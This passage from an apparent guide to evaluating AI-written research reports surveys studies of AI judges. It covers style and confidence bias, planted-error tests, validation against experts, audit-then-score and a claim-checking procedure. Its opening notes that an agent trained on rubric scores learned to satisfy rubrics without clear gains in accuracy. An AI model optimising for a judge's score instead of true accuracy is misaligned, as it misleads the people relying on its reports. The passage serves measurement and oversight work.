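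That average covers four benchmarks, all of which use AI judges and written criteria to score reports. One used questions held out from the agent's training data. The gain shows that the agent learned to satisfy rubrics better, including ones it hadn't trained on. To find out whether its reports also became more accurate, an evaluator would have to compare their claims with outside evidence, using a method that played no part in the training.

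## Testing whether an AI judge notices errors or rewards polish

A rubric score is only as reliable as the AI judge that applies the rubric. ReportLogic used two kinds of test that can show what a judge responds to. One changes only a report's style, which should leave the score unchanged, and the other adds an error while keeping the style, which should lower the score.

A judge has to pass both tests. One that gives every report 8 out of 10 passes the first, because polish doesn't raise its scores, but fails the second, because errors don't lower them. One that notices errors but also rewards tables may still rank a flawed report with tables above a sound one without them.

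Both tests need a baseline, because judges often give the same text different scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models each review ten papers ten times. On a 10-point scale, the standard deviation of the scores for a single paper was about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and 1.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A half-point change after one edit therefore means little unless it recurs across many reports.

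### Formatting and length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

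Two people and 30 pairs give only a rough idea of human preferences, and the texts were answers to questions, not research reports. But most of the judges differed from the people by at least 16 percentage points, and a preference for headings and bullets would matter at least as much for reports, which use many of them.

Length had a less consistent effect. Soumik also lengthened 50 answers with elaboration that added no facts. Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models tended to prefer the longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o had no clear preference. An evaluator therefore can't assume a trick that works on one judge will work on another.

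When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, their preference for formatting shrank but remained. Claude Sonnet 4 chose formatted answers over plain ones by a margin of 68 percentage points without this instruction and 49 with it. Converting all reports to the same format before judging them is a more direct solution.

### Fluency and confidence

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested subtler style changes on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. One version imitated native academic English and another imitated non-native academic English. Both were grammatical, but the native version had a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences. The other two versions expressed the same findings, one confidently and one cautiously. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately.

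| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Native version scored higher | Non-native version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |

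In the remaining cases, the two versions got the same score. Every reviewer favored the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. Its scores also agreed best with those of human reviewers, so agreement with experts doesn't rule out this bias.

Language proficiency alone had little effect on scores, and none of the differences was statistically significant. To check that the reviewers could detect the difference in proficiency, the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style. It then gave the native version the higher score 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Under ordinary instructions, it mostly ignored the difference.

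The reviewers seem to penalize hedging more than they reward confidence. The cautious versions had about 14 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers tested.

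Confidence is also more than style, because a hedge weakens a claim. The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve the strength of each finding, but their automatic consistency check gave the cautious versions the lowest score of the four. Suitable caution is part of a research report's substance, so a judge that penalizes hedges will tend to favor overconfident reports.

### Stable scores that mean little

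Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, ran both kinds of test on 600 research ideas drawn from conference papers. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, has 15 versions of each idea. Some change only the style, for example by adding a grand vision or stressing novelty. Others change the substance, by removing the supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. A few combine the two, such as a hollow idea in visionary language. The benchmark has three measures:

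- **Style shift:** the average difference between the score of a restyled idea and that of a neutral paraphrase.
- **Substance recognition:** how often the version with better substance scores higher.
- **Resistance to packaging:** how often a sound idea in plain language scores higher than a weak one in persuasive language.

These are the averages for four general-purpose judges:

| Method | Style shift (lower is better) | Substance recognition | Resistance to packaging |
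|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |
| Judge told to consider the influence of style | 0.58 | 55% | 57% |
| Judge helped by a trained style detector | 0.50 | 76% | 90% |

Telling the AI judges to think about style barely helped. A style detector, which is a small model, was also tested. It identifies the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral wording, and tells the judge not to reward that style. The detector reduced the style shift only slightly, but it greatly improved the judges' ability to recognize substance.

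A low style shift can also be misleading. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a shift of only 0.08 when it received a fixed list of background papers, but it failed every comparison on the other two measures. Ji and colleagues conclude that it gave nearly everything the same score.

The four general-purpose judges were two Qwen3.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

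### Planting one error

The corrupted reports that tested DREAM and DEEPRUBRIC each contained several faults. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, set judges a harder task by planting only one. Their benchmark, REFLECT, covers both finished reports and research logs, which record an agent's reasoning, its searches and what they returned. They made each test pair as follows:

1. They took a report or log from a strong agent and chose a type of error and a place to put it.
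2. They checked that this type of error wasn't already there.
3. A language model rewrote only the chosen passage or step. It had to introduce the error but keep the text fluent and plausible.
4. Software removed failed edits, such as those that changed nothing of substance.
5. Two annotators confirmed that the error was present in the edited version and absent from the original, and that the edit had caused no other major fault.

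The result was 200 pairs of reports and 272 pairs of logs, with 17 types of error. These are some of the edits to reports:

| Type of error | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Selenate fertilizer enriches crops | Selenite, a different compound, enriches them |
| Wrong citation | Two neighboring claims, each with its own source | The two source numbers are swapped |
| Incoherence | One traffic model for predictable congestion, another for congestion that the fleet causes | The two models are swapped |
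| Incomplete coverage | An explanation of how a method combines market data with an investor's views | A statement that the method combines them |
| Drift from the topic | What universities need to move teaching online | How to design learning software |
| Poor language | "A system … admits" | "A system … admit" |

The last type, which makes up 30 of the 200 report pairs, tests whether a judge detects bad polish. An evaluator interested in substance can ignore these pairs.

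Each judge scored the two versions separately on several qualities. It succeeded if the original's average score was higher. The table shows how often each of the 14 judges succeeded on reports and on two kinds of error in logs:

| Judge | Reports | Reasoning in logs | Tool use in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% | 26.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 45.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 37.1% | 34.8% |
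| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 37.1% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 19.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 24.1% | 28.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.5% | 15.0% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.0% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5% | 32.6% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
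| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

With 200 pairs, chance alone could move a score near the top of the reports column by about 7 points either way, so the order of the best few judges is uncertain. But the scores are clearly low, since even GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, succeeded on only 52% of the report pairs with invented facts, wrong citations or missing evidence.

### Why a score below 50% isn't worse than guessing

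REFLECT counts a tie as a miss. Suppose a judge scores 100 pairs and rates the original higher in 40, the edited version higher in 10, and both the same in 50. It gets 40%, although it was right in 80% of the pairs it didn't tie. A judge that tied just as often and chose at random in the rest would get 25%.

Qwen3-32B succeeded on 39.5% of the report pairs but on none of the 140 pairs with reasoning errors in logs. Random scores would have produced some successes, so it presumably failed because it gave both versions of nearly every log the same score.

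A judge that rates the flawed and correct versions equally has still missed the error. But evaluators should count these ties separately from wrong preferences, because a judge that gives ties may need a finer scale or shorter passages, while one that often prefers the flawed version is unsafe to use.

A judge can pass the test without noticing the error, because scores vary from run to run. Shah and colleagues used a stricter rule in their test with outdated internet standards. A judge got credit only if it named the outdated document and gave its replacement as the reason.

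### Small errors in long texts

One reason judges miss planted errors is that a single error barely changes the average quality of a long report. Suppose a report has 40 passages that each deserve 8 out of 10, and an error lowers one of them to 4. The average falls from 8.0 to 7.9, and a judge that scores in whole numbers will still give the report an 8.

Wang, He and colleagues therefore also had four judges score only the passage that contained the edit. They tried this with a rubric, which asked for marks on separate qualities, and without one, when the judge gave a single overall mark. The success rates for reports were:

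| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Passage, no rubric | Passage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |

For GPT-5.4, judging passages without a rubric added 3 points, using a rubric on the whole report added 6, and judging passages with a rubric added 23. Part of the rubric's benefit may be that averaging several marks produces fewer ties than giving a single mark.

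These gains would probably be smaller in practice. REFLECT gave the judge the passage with the error, so the judge didn't have to search the whole report for it. Someone evaluating a new report has to score all 40 passages without an original to compare them with, and the judge may mark down some that are sound.

With a rubric, judging single steps raised GPT-5.4's score on reasoning errors in logs from 37.1% to 55.7%, but the model did just as well without a rubric (56.4%). Wang, He and colleagues suggest that scoring several qualities across a long log can confuse a judge more than it helps.

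Some errors are easier to catch by reading the whole text. A passage about learning software may be accurate and well written, and only someone who has the question and the rest of the report in mind will notice that it is off topic. REFLECT's judges also did better with the whole log when the error was shallow reflection, meaning that the agent summarized its results without identifying what was still missing. Evaluators should therefore have the judge read the report passage by passage, then once as a whole.

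Length alone doesn't explain AI judges' errors. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human judgments of research reports, surveys and other long texts. The texts in its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, average about 9,250 tokens (words or parts of words). The AI judges' accuracy fell fairly consistently as texts got longer in three of the six datasets, but not in the other three.

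### Errors that require a source

A second reason is that a judge may lack the information it needs. It can't tell from a report's wording alone that two citations were swapped or that "selenate" should be "selenite". To catch such errors, it needs knowledge of the subject or has to check the source.

An AI judge can also mark a correct fact as false. *DeepResearch RewardBench* describes two reports on Chinese films that gave the same correct box-office figure for *Nezha 2*, about $2.1 billion. The judge, Qwen3-235B, misread a Chinese unit worth 100 million as a billion and called the figure in one report a fabrication. It didn't flag the same figure in the other report.

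Access to the sources helps if the judge can find the relevant part. In Shah and colleagues' test, where judges saw just two short abstracts, the best ones caught nearly every outdated citation. In REFLECT, the material the agent retrieved is scattered through a long research log. When the planted error was a wrong source or an invented fact, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded only 52% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests giving the judge the relevant extract instead of everything the agent read.

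### Criteria that reward appearance

An AI judge with vague criteria can reward an answer for looking thorough when it isn't. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The roughly 12,000-token answer covered software commands and general background at length but included only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

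*DeepResearch RewardBench* examined 52 wrong judgments by three models to identify the causes of the errors. The models had compared reports on the same question without seeing the rubric that determined the right answer.

| What went wrong | Judgments |
|---|---|
| The judge valued qualities that the rubric didn't | 33 |
| The judge lacked or misread a fact | 4 |
| The judge overlooked missing or fictional sources | 4 |
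| The judge took layout or length for depth | 4 |
| Other, mainly missing explanations | 7 |

In one of the cases about sources, one report on how neural networks learn had 40 real references and the other had none. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the second for specific details such as a "60.82% power reduction", even though it wrote that the citations might not be real. In a case about layout, DeepSeek-V3 chose a report with diagrams, code and performance figures from a blog over one that cited the official specification.

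These cases account for only eight of the 52 errors. The largest group is harder to interpret, because some of its errors may be disagreements about what matters. In one example, the judges preferred a report for its recent sources and concrete test results, while the rubric gave more weight to explaining why one training method works better than another. A reader might side with the judges. The answers counted as correct also came from other AI judges, and the human annotators who checked them initially agreed with one another only 63% of the time.

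If the largest group of errors comes from judges choosing their own criteria, giving them better criteria should help. In LongJudgeBench, rubrics raised the judges' average accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%. On a second set, which kept the original tables and layout, accuracy rose only from 42% to 48%. Rubrics slightly lowered accuracy in judging the insight of medical reviews, where applying a rubric requires specialist knowledge.

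### Scoring reports one at a time or side by side

AI judges distinguish reports much more accurately when they compare them directly than when they score them separately. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better of two reports 80% of the time when it compared them, but only 51% when it scored each one separately. Averaged over the models tested, direct comparison was 25 percentage points more accurate with two reports and 28 points more accurate with four. Ties were common in separate scoring because the judges gave so many reports 80 or 85 out of 100.

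An AI judge's preference between two reports can depend on the order in which they appear. Chen and colleagues showed judges each pair of texts in both orders. When the texts were medical reviews, GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times, and therefore a different text, for 56% of pairs. Kimi K2.6 did so for 23%.

The usual precaution is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the two texts, and to call the result a tie if the verdicts differ. When one text really is better, this can turn a correct verdict into a tie. Soumik tried it on 200 pairs in which the worse answer had superficial appeal, and four of the five judges lost between 4 and 11 percentage points of accuracy for this reason. Step-by-step reasoning worked better on these pairs for most of the judges, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

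Reasoning doesn't always help AI judges. In LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy fell from 58% to 53% with its reasoning mode on. In REFLECT, reasoning mainly helped stronger judges score finished reports with a rubric.

Comparing reports can't show whether the better one is good enough to use. An evaluator who has only one report can ask the judge to compare it with a reference report, as RACE does, or to check its passages one by one.

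### Whether newer judges do better

In REFLECT, the newest judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were worse at noticing errors in reports than GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, which are older and cheaper to run, though some of the gaps are within the margin of error. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the best at noticing errors in tool use. Google's models also improved on reports, from 4.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 24.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 32.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

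General ability was also a poor guide to judging accuracy in LongJudgeBench. GPT-5.2 matched human judgments at most 53% of the time on average, whichever aids it had. The best result was 67%, from Qwen3-Max when it also received reference material. The average over all 32 combinations of judge and method was 56%.

Newer models can also have style bias. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both favored confidently written papers. None of these studies used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra as a judge, and the mixed results from earlier models make it hard to predict how these two would do.

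An evaluator can check whether an AI judge notices errors or rewards polish by testing it on reports similar to those it will score. The test needs a few dozen reports that someone has already checked, each with a restyled copy and a copy containing one planted error. The judge should score every version several times, with the same prompt and rubric as in the real evaluation, because REFLECT's results for a single model changed greatly with the method.

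## Checking the scores against human experts

A judge may detect planted errors and still rank reports differently from a knowledgeable reader. The usual check is to show experts two or more reports on the same question, ask which they prefer, and count how often that report also gets the highest automatic score. Hwang and colleagues list 12 benchmarks of research reports, including their own, whose designers compared the scores with expert judgments. Six of the 12 used experts' preferences between reports.

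For *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research, annotators ranked reports from seven systems on 30 tasks without knowing which system wrote each one. Their overall ranking agreed with the benchmark's on 19 of the 21 pairs of systems. Two random rankings would agree this closely less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the benchmark can rank systems, but weaker evidence that it scores any single report correctly, because averaging over 30 tasks hides errors in individual scores.

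### What agreement with preferences leaves open

Suppose a benchmark's "citation quality" score only counts links. If the systems that experts prefer happen to add more links, the score will agree with the experts, and its designers may conclude that it measures citation quality. Conversely, a sound citation score may look bad because the experts chose reports for their explanations and never opened a source.

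The criteria experts are given affect which scores their judgments can validate. *QUEST* (2026) describes an evaluation of a research agent, also called QUEST, in which four annotators ranked reports on 100 tasks by readability, insight, comprehensiveness and how well they followed instructions. The annotators didn't know which system wrote each report, and the order was random. But source support wasn't among the criteria, so agreement with this ranking couldn't validate a citation check.

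Designers can also tune a judge to agree with the experts it is tested against. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had three experts score reports on 120 questions, then adjusted the judge's prompts until its scores were close to theirs. Experts then ranked three other reports on each of the same questions, and the judge's rankings matched theirs 61.11% of the time. That can't be the share of complete rankings that matched, because 61.11% of 120 isn't a whole number. It is probably the share of individual positions or of pairs of reports, which guessing would get right about 33% or 50% of the time, respectively. A fairer test would use questions that weren't used in the tuning.

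### Experts against the ScholarQA-CS2 score

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI examined this kind of validation using ScholarQA-CS2, whose score is the average of four metrics: answer recall (coverage of the necessary points), answer relevance (the share of paragraphs on topic), citation precision and citation recall.

Five hired experts judged the reports. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree; four specialized in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 computer science questions, experts read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts judged each set of three reports, and the rankings produced 600 pairs of reports.

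The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark agreed with the experts on 51.6%. Both figures count it as a disagreement when one verdict is a tie and the other picks a winner. The paper says agreement between the experts rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, even if all the remaining 45% of pairs were such cases. The 82.9% would fit giving these cases full credit, which would mean the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

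The benchmark and the experts agreed more closely when ranking systems than when ranking single reports. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. On the pairs where the experts agreed with each other, it was 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for single reports. Much of the disagreement about systems came from Elicit, a literature-review tool that the benchmark ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rose to 0.70, or 1.00 where the experts agreed. But that leaves only five systems, and the researchers removed Elicit after seeing how much of the disagreement it accounted for.

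Even the original result is uncertain, because it covers only six systems. The two published rankings agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of systems, and two random rankings would agree on at least that many about one time in seven.

### Asking about each metric separately

In two smaller experiments, the experts also rated each report on the four metrics. They flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked five to eight central claims against the evidence. This raised the time per comparison to 90 minutes. In the first experiment, four computer scientists judged questions in or near their own fields (60 pairs). In the second, all five experts judged questions they had written about topics they knew intimately (75 pairs). The table shows how often the benchmark agreed with them:

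| Benchmark's score | Familiar field: overall preference | Familiar field: same metric | Own questions: overall preference | Own questions: same metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

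Answer recall barely agreed with the experts' preferences, but its agreement more than doubled when the experts instead judged what the metric is meant to measure. The experts also differed in what they valued. One tended to prefer reports they had rated highly for relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to citation recall and relevance.

Citation precision didn't improve, possibly because the experts had often checked different claims from the AI judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with the judge on whether a claim was fully supported in 69% of cases, and on individual citations in 75%. In 85% of the disagreements about claims, only the judge had accepted the claim as fully supported, so the benchmark's citation scores are probably too generous.

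Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge is more like someone who knows the general field than like a specialist. The overall scores give some support for this, since agreement was lower on the experts' own questions. But with 60 or 75 pairs, chance can move each percentage by more than 10 points either way. The second experiment also used different questions and replaced Elicit with another system.

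A second follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters. The experts reviewed 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, and they saw the judge's reasons where available. They insisted on their own verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time, whether they had written the question themselves or it was just in a field they knew. On questions they had written, they were less likely to switch to the judge's verdict and more likely to call the difference subjective.

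The choice of systems also affects the agreement rate. When the comparison covered only a strong and a weak system, the experts agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs, and the benchmark agreed with them on 83.7%. For the two best systems, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. A benchmark's designers can therefore get a high agreement rate by comparing systems that are easy to tell apart.

The study recommends using overall preferences only to compare systems. To validate a metric, researchers should give experts the same instructions that the AI judge receives. They should recruit specialists if the metric requires detailed knowledge, but people from the broader field if the judge is meant to stand in for a general reader.

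### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Low agreement among experts can make an AI judge look better than an expert. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. On average, two people agreed with each other 58% of the time, while the AI judge agreed with one person 68% of the time.

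A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. If 70% of experts prefer the same report in each pair, two randomly chosen experts agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. This is true whether the majority noticed better evidence or just liked better formatting. The study also had only ten pairs, so the judge's agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

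### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

Judging whether a claim is well supported is less a matter of taste than judging which report is better, so specialists might be reliable at it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this while building DeepFact, using PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, which research agents answered. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

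A quarter of the claims the students checked had answers the researchers already knew. The researchers made false claims by altering real sentences from the reports, such as by swapping the studies credited with two findings or changing "one among the factors" to "the primary factor". For true claims, they chose narrow ones with a citation, then had a model and a person confirm that the source supported them. The students knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but not which claims were tests.

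Working without AI help, the students judged about 60.8% of these claims correctly, or 87 of 143. Of the 143 claims, 120 were false and 23 were true, so the students must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the false ones, depending on how many true ones they wrongly rejected. One reading by one specialist is clearly not a dependable answer key.

### Audit-then-score

The researchers' remedy is to treat the experts' labels as a first draft that AI verifiers can challenge. The procedure, called audit-then-score, works as follows:

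1. Experts label the claims without help, which creates the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI verifier, the challenger, checks every claim and gives a verdict with reasons.
3. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence.
4. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
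5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives its score against that version.
6. A stronger verifier can then start another round.

In the experiment, the same experts acted as auditors. The first challenger was a general research agent running on GPT-4.1, and the next two were versions of the DeepFact-Eval verifier, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The experts' accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% unaided to 80.4% with the first challenger, about 86% with the second, and 90.9% with the third. Some descriptions count four rounds, but the abstract of Huang and colleagues' July 2026 version shows that the first was unaided.

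### Whether experts audit better than they label

The most informative result is a breakdown of how the experts responded to a challenger. The paper gives it in percentages, which match the first audit and convert to these numbers of claims:

| Expert alone | AI verifier | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
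| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts accepted 32 of 40 good corrections and rejected 19 of 23 bad ones. They ended with 115 right answers, compared with 87 on their own and 104 for the verifier, so they were doing more than copying it. The 16 errors they shared with the verifier remained because the procedure sends only disagreements to the auditor.

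The later gains are harder to interpret because most of the claims were unsupported. The researchers aimed for four unsupported claims to each supported one, and the test set had more than five. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, well above the experts' unaided score and only ten claims short of their final one. Experts who only became more suspicious with each round would therefore have improved too. Separate accuracy figures for supported and unsupported claims would settle this, although with only 23 supported claims, each mistake on one would change that figure by more than four points. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported, so rejecting claims by habit would cause many more errors on those.

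The experiment also had no group that checked the claims a second time without AI evidence, so some of the experts' improvement may come from the extra time and familiarity they gained by seeing the same claims repeatedly. Auditing also improved accuracy without experts. When one AI verifier audited another, the result was more accurate than the audited verifier alone in every pairing.

A good search can expose errors like an altered number or a swapped source. The experts might gain less from a challenger when the dispute is over whether a body of evidence justifies a broad conclusion. The study supports giving experts evidence to examine instead of asking them for a verdict from scratch, but it doesn't show that they have a special talent for auditing.

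### Persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts

An auditor who reads an AI verifier's reasons may accept a bad argument because it is well written. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people AI answers to science and mathematics problems they were unlikely to solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75% and about 58%. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68% and about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences for wrong answers could be due to chance.

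A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass. Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not measurably improve their accuracy.

Explanations can help when readers are able to test them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. AI explanations raised their agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong AI answers they overcame from 27.5% to 47.5%. LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so readers can check an explanation against the text.

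DeepFact's auditors were in a better position than most of these participants, because they knew the subject and had already reached their own verdict. But the verifiers they audited were meant to reach correct verdicts. An evaluator could measure the risk of auditors being misled by adding some well-argued challenges for verdicts known to be wrong and counting how many the auditors accept. Auditors should also see the case for the existing label and open the sources behind both that case and the challenge.

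### Choosing raters and questions

Raters should resemble the people whose judgment the score is supposed to predict. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge's scores with experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, but their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarized it. Consistent raters may therefore be measuring something other than what the evaluator needs. News summaries are much shorter than research reports, but anyone reporting agreement with human raters should still say who the raters were.

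The raters should answer one question per metric, in the same terms as the judge, and also give an overall preference. For DRBench Pro, Huang, Yan and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports separately for breadth, depth and overall quality. They correlated the ratings with the scores within each research question, so that easy questions couldn't inflate the results, and Kendall's tau averaged between 0.70 and 0.75. It is also useful to check that the breadth score matches the breadth ratings better than it matches the depth ratings. If it doesn't, the experts may have based all three ratings on one general impression.

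### Sample size, formatting and disagreement

For an agreement rate near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 1 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of independent pairs of reports. That is 10 percentage points for 100 pairs and 5 for 400. Three reports on one question make three pairs, but these aren't independent, so adding questions reduces the margin of error more than adding reports on the same question. The cost of expert time limits how many comparisons are possible. At the stated times and average pay of $31 an hour, the 200 comparisons in the ScholarQA-CS2 study, each done twice, would have taken about 320 hours and cost about $10,000.

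Evaluators should always hide the systems' names and randomize the order of reports. Whether they should also standardize the formatting depends on the question. In *DSArena* (2026), which compares data science agents, people favored reports with more figures and pages than AI judges did. Converting all reports to one plain format reduces this influence when the question is about substance. But the conversion can damage a report, and Hwang and colleagues suspect that theirs contributed to the experts' low opinion of Elicit. Someone should compare each converted report with the original before the experts see it. If the question is whether readers would find the product useful, the experts should see the original.

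Evaluators also need to choose a measure of agreement before they see the results. The plan for a study of AI-written humanitarian reports, *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name the statistic. All four AI judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one did on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. One judge that agreed with the human labels 79% of the time had a kappa of 0.59.

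When experts compare two reports, evaluators should publish how often two experts chose the same report, chose different ones, or disagreed only because one called a tie. They should publish the same counts for the judge against each expert. Readers can then tell whether a 55% agreement rate means that the experts contradicted each other or that they mostly found the reports about equally good.

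## Combining the checks into one evaluation

Every check described so far misses some kinds of error, so an evaluator has to combine several. The quickest checks should come first because they can end an audit early. If half of a report's references are invented, for example, the evaluator doesn't need to check its reasoning.

| Check, in order | Apply it to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources exist? | Every reference | Almost nothing by program, plus a manual lookup for each flag |
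| Does the report follow the instructions and avoid contradicting itself? | The whole report | One careful reading |
| Do the sources support the claims? | A sample of claims | Under $1 per 1,000 claims with a cheap verifier, far more by hand |
| Are the claims true and current? | Central and fast-changing claims | $0.21 to $1.16 per claim with DeepFact-Eval |
| What is missing? | The whole report | Writing a list of required points |
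| Do the conclusions follow? | The main conclusions | Time from someone who knows the subject |

### Auditing one report

One person can audit a single report as follows:

1. Before opening the report, write down the decision it will inform and the points that a good answer needs. Someone who reads a fluent report first may accept its outline as the complete list.
2. Run every reference through a lookup program. Check each flagged reference by hand, since most flags can be false alarms when invented references are rare.
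3. Read the report once. Mark its main conclusions, any instructions it ignores and any figures that conflict.
4. Choose about 40 claims and open their sources. Label each claim as supported, overstated, on the same topic only, or irrelevant to its source, and list unreadable sources separately.
5. Search outside the report for evidence on every claim that a main conclusion depends on, and on anything that may have changed recently, such as a price or a law.
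6. Compare the report with the list from step 1. Check whether it cites two or three works that any good report on the subject would include.
7. For each main conclusion, write out the evidence and the assumption that connects them. Check that the wording is no more confident than the evidence allows.
8. Record a separate result for each check and compare it with a minimum chosen in advance.

Step 4 takes the longest. In a pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim could take hours to verify and that people's attention faded during a session, so it makes sense to check the most important claims first and spread the work over several sessions.

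### Choosing which claims to check

Huang and colleagues sampled 40 claims from each report by importance and risk. They rated each claim's importance by what would happen to the report without it. The last two columns apply the example quotas in their paper to a sample of 40.

| Importance | Effect of deleting the claim | Share of sample | Claims out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, backbone | The main conclusion no longer stands | 40% | 16 |
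| 4, critical support | The argument becomes much weaker | 35% | 14 |
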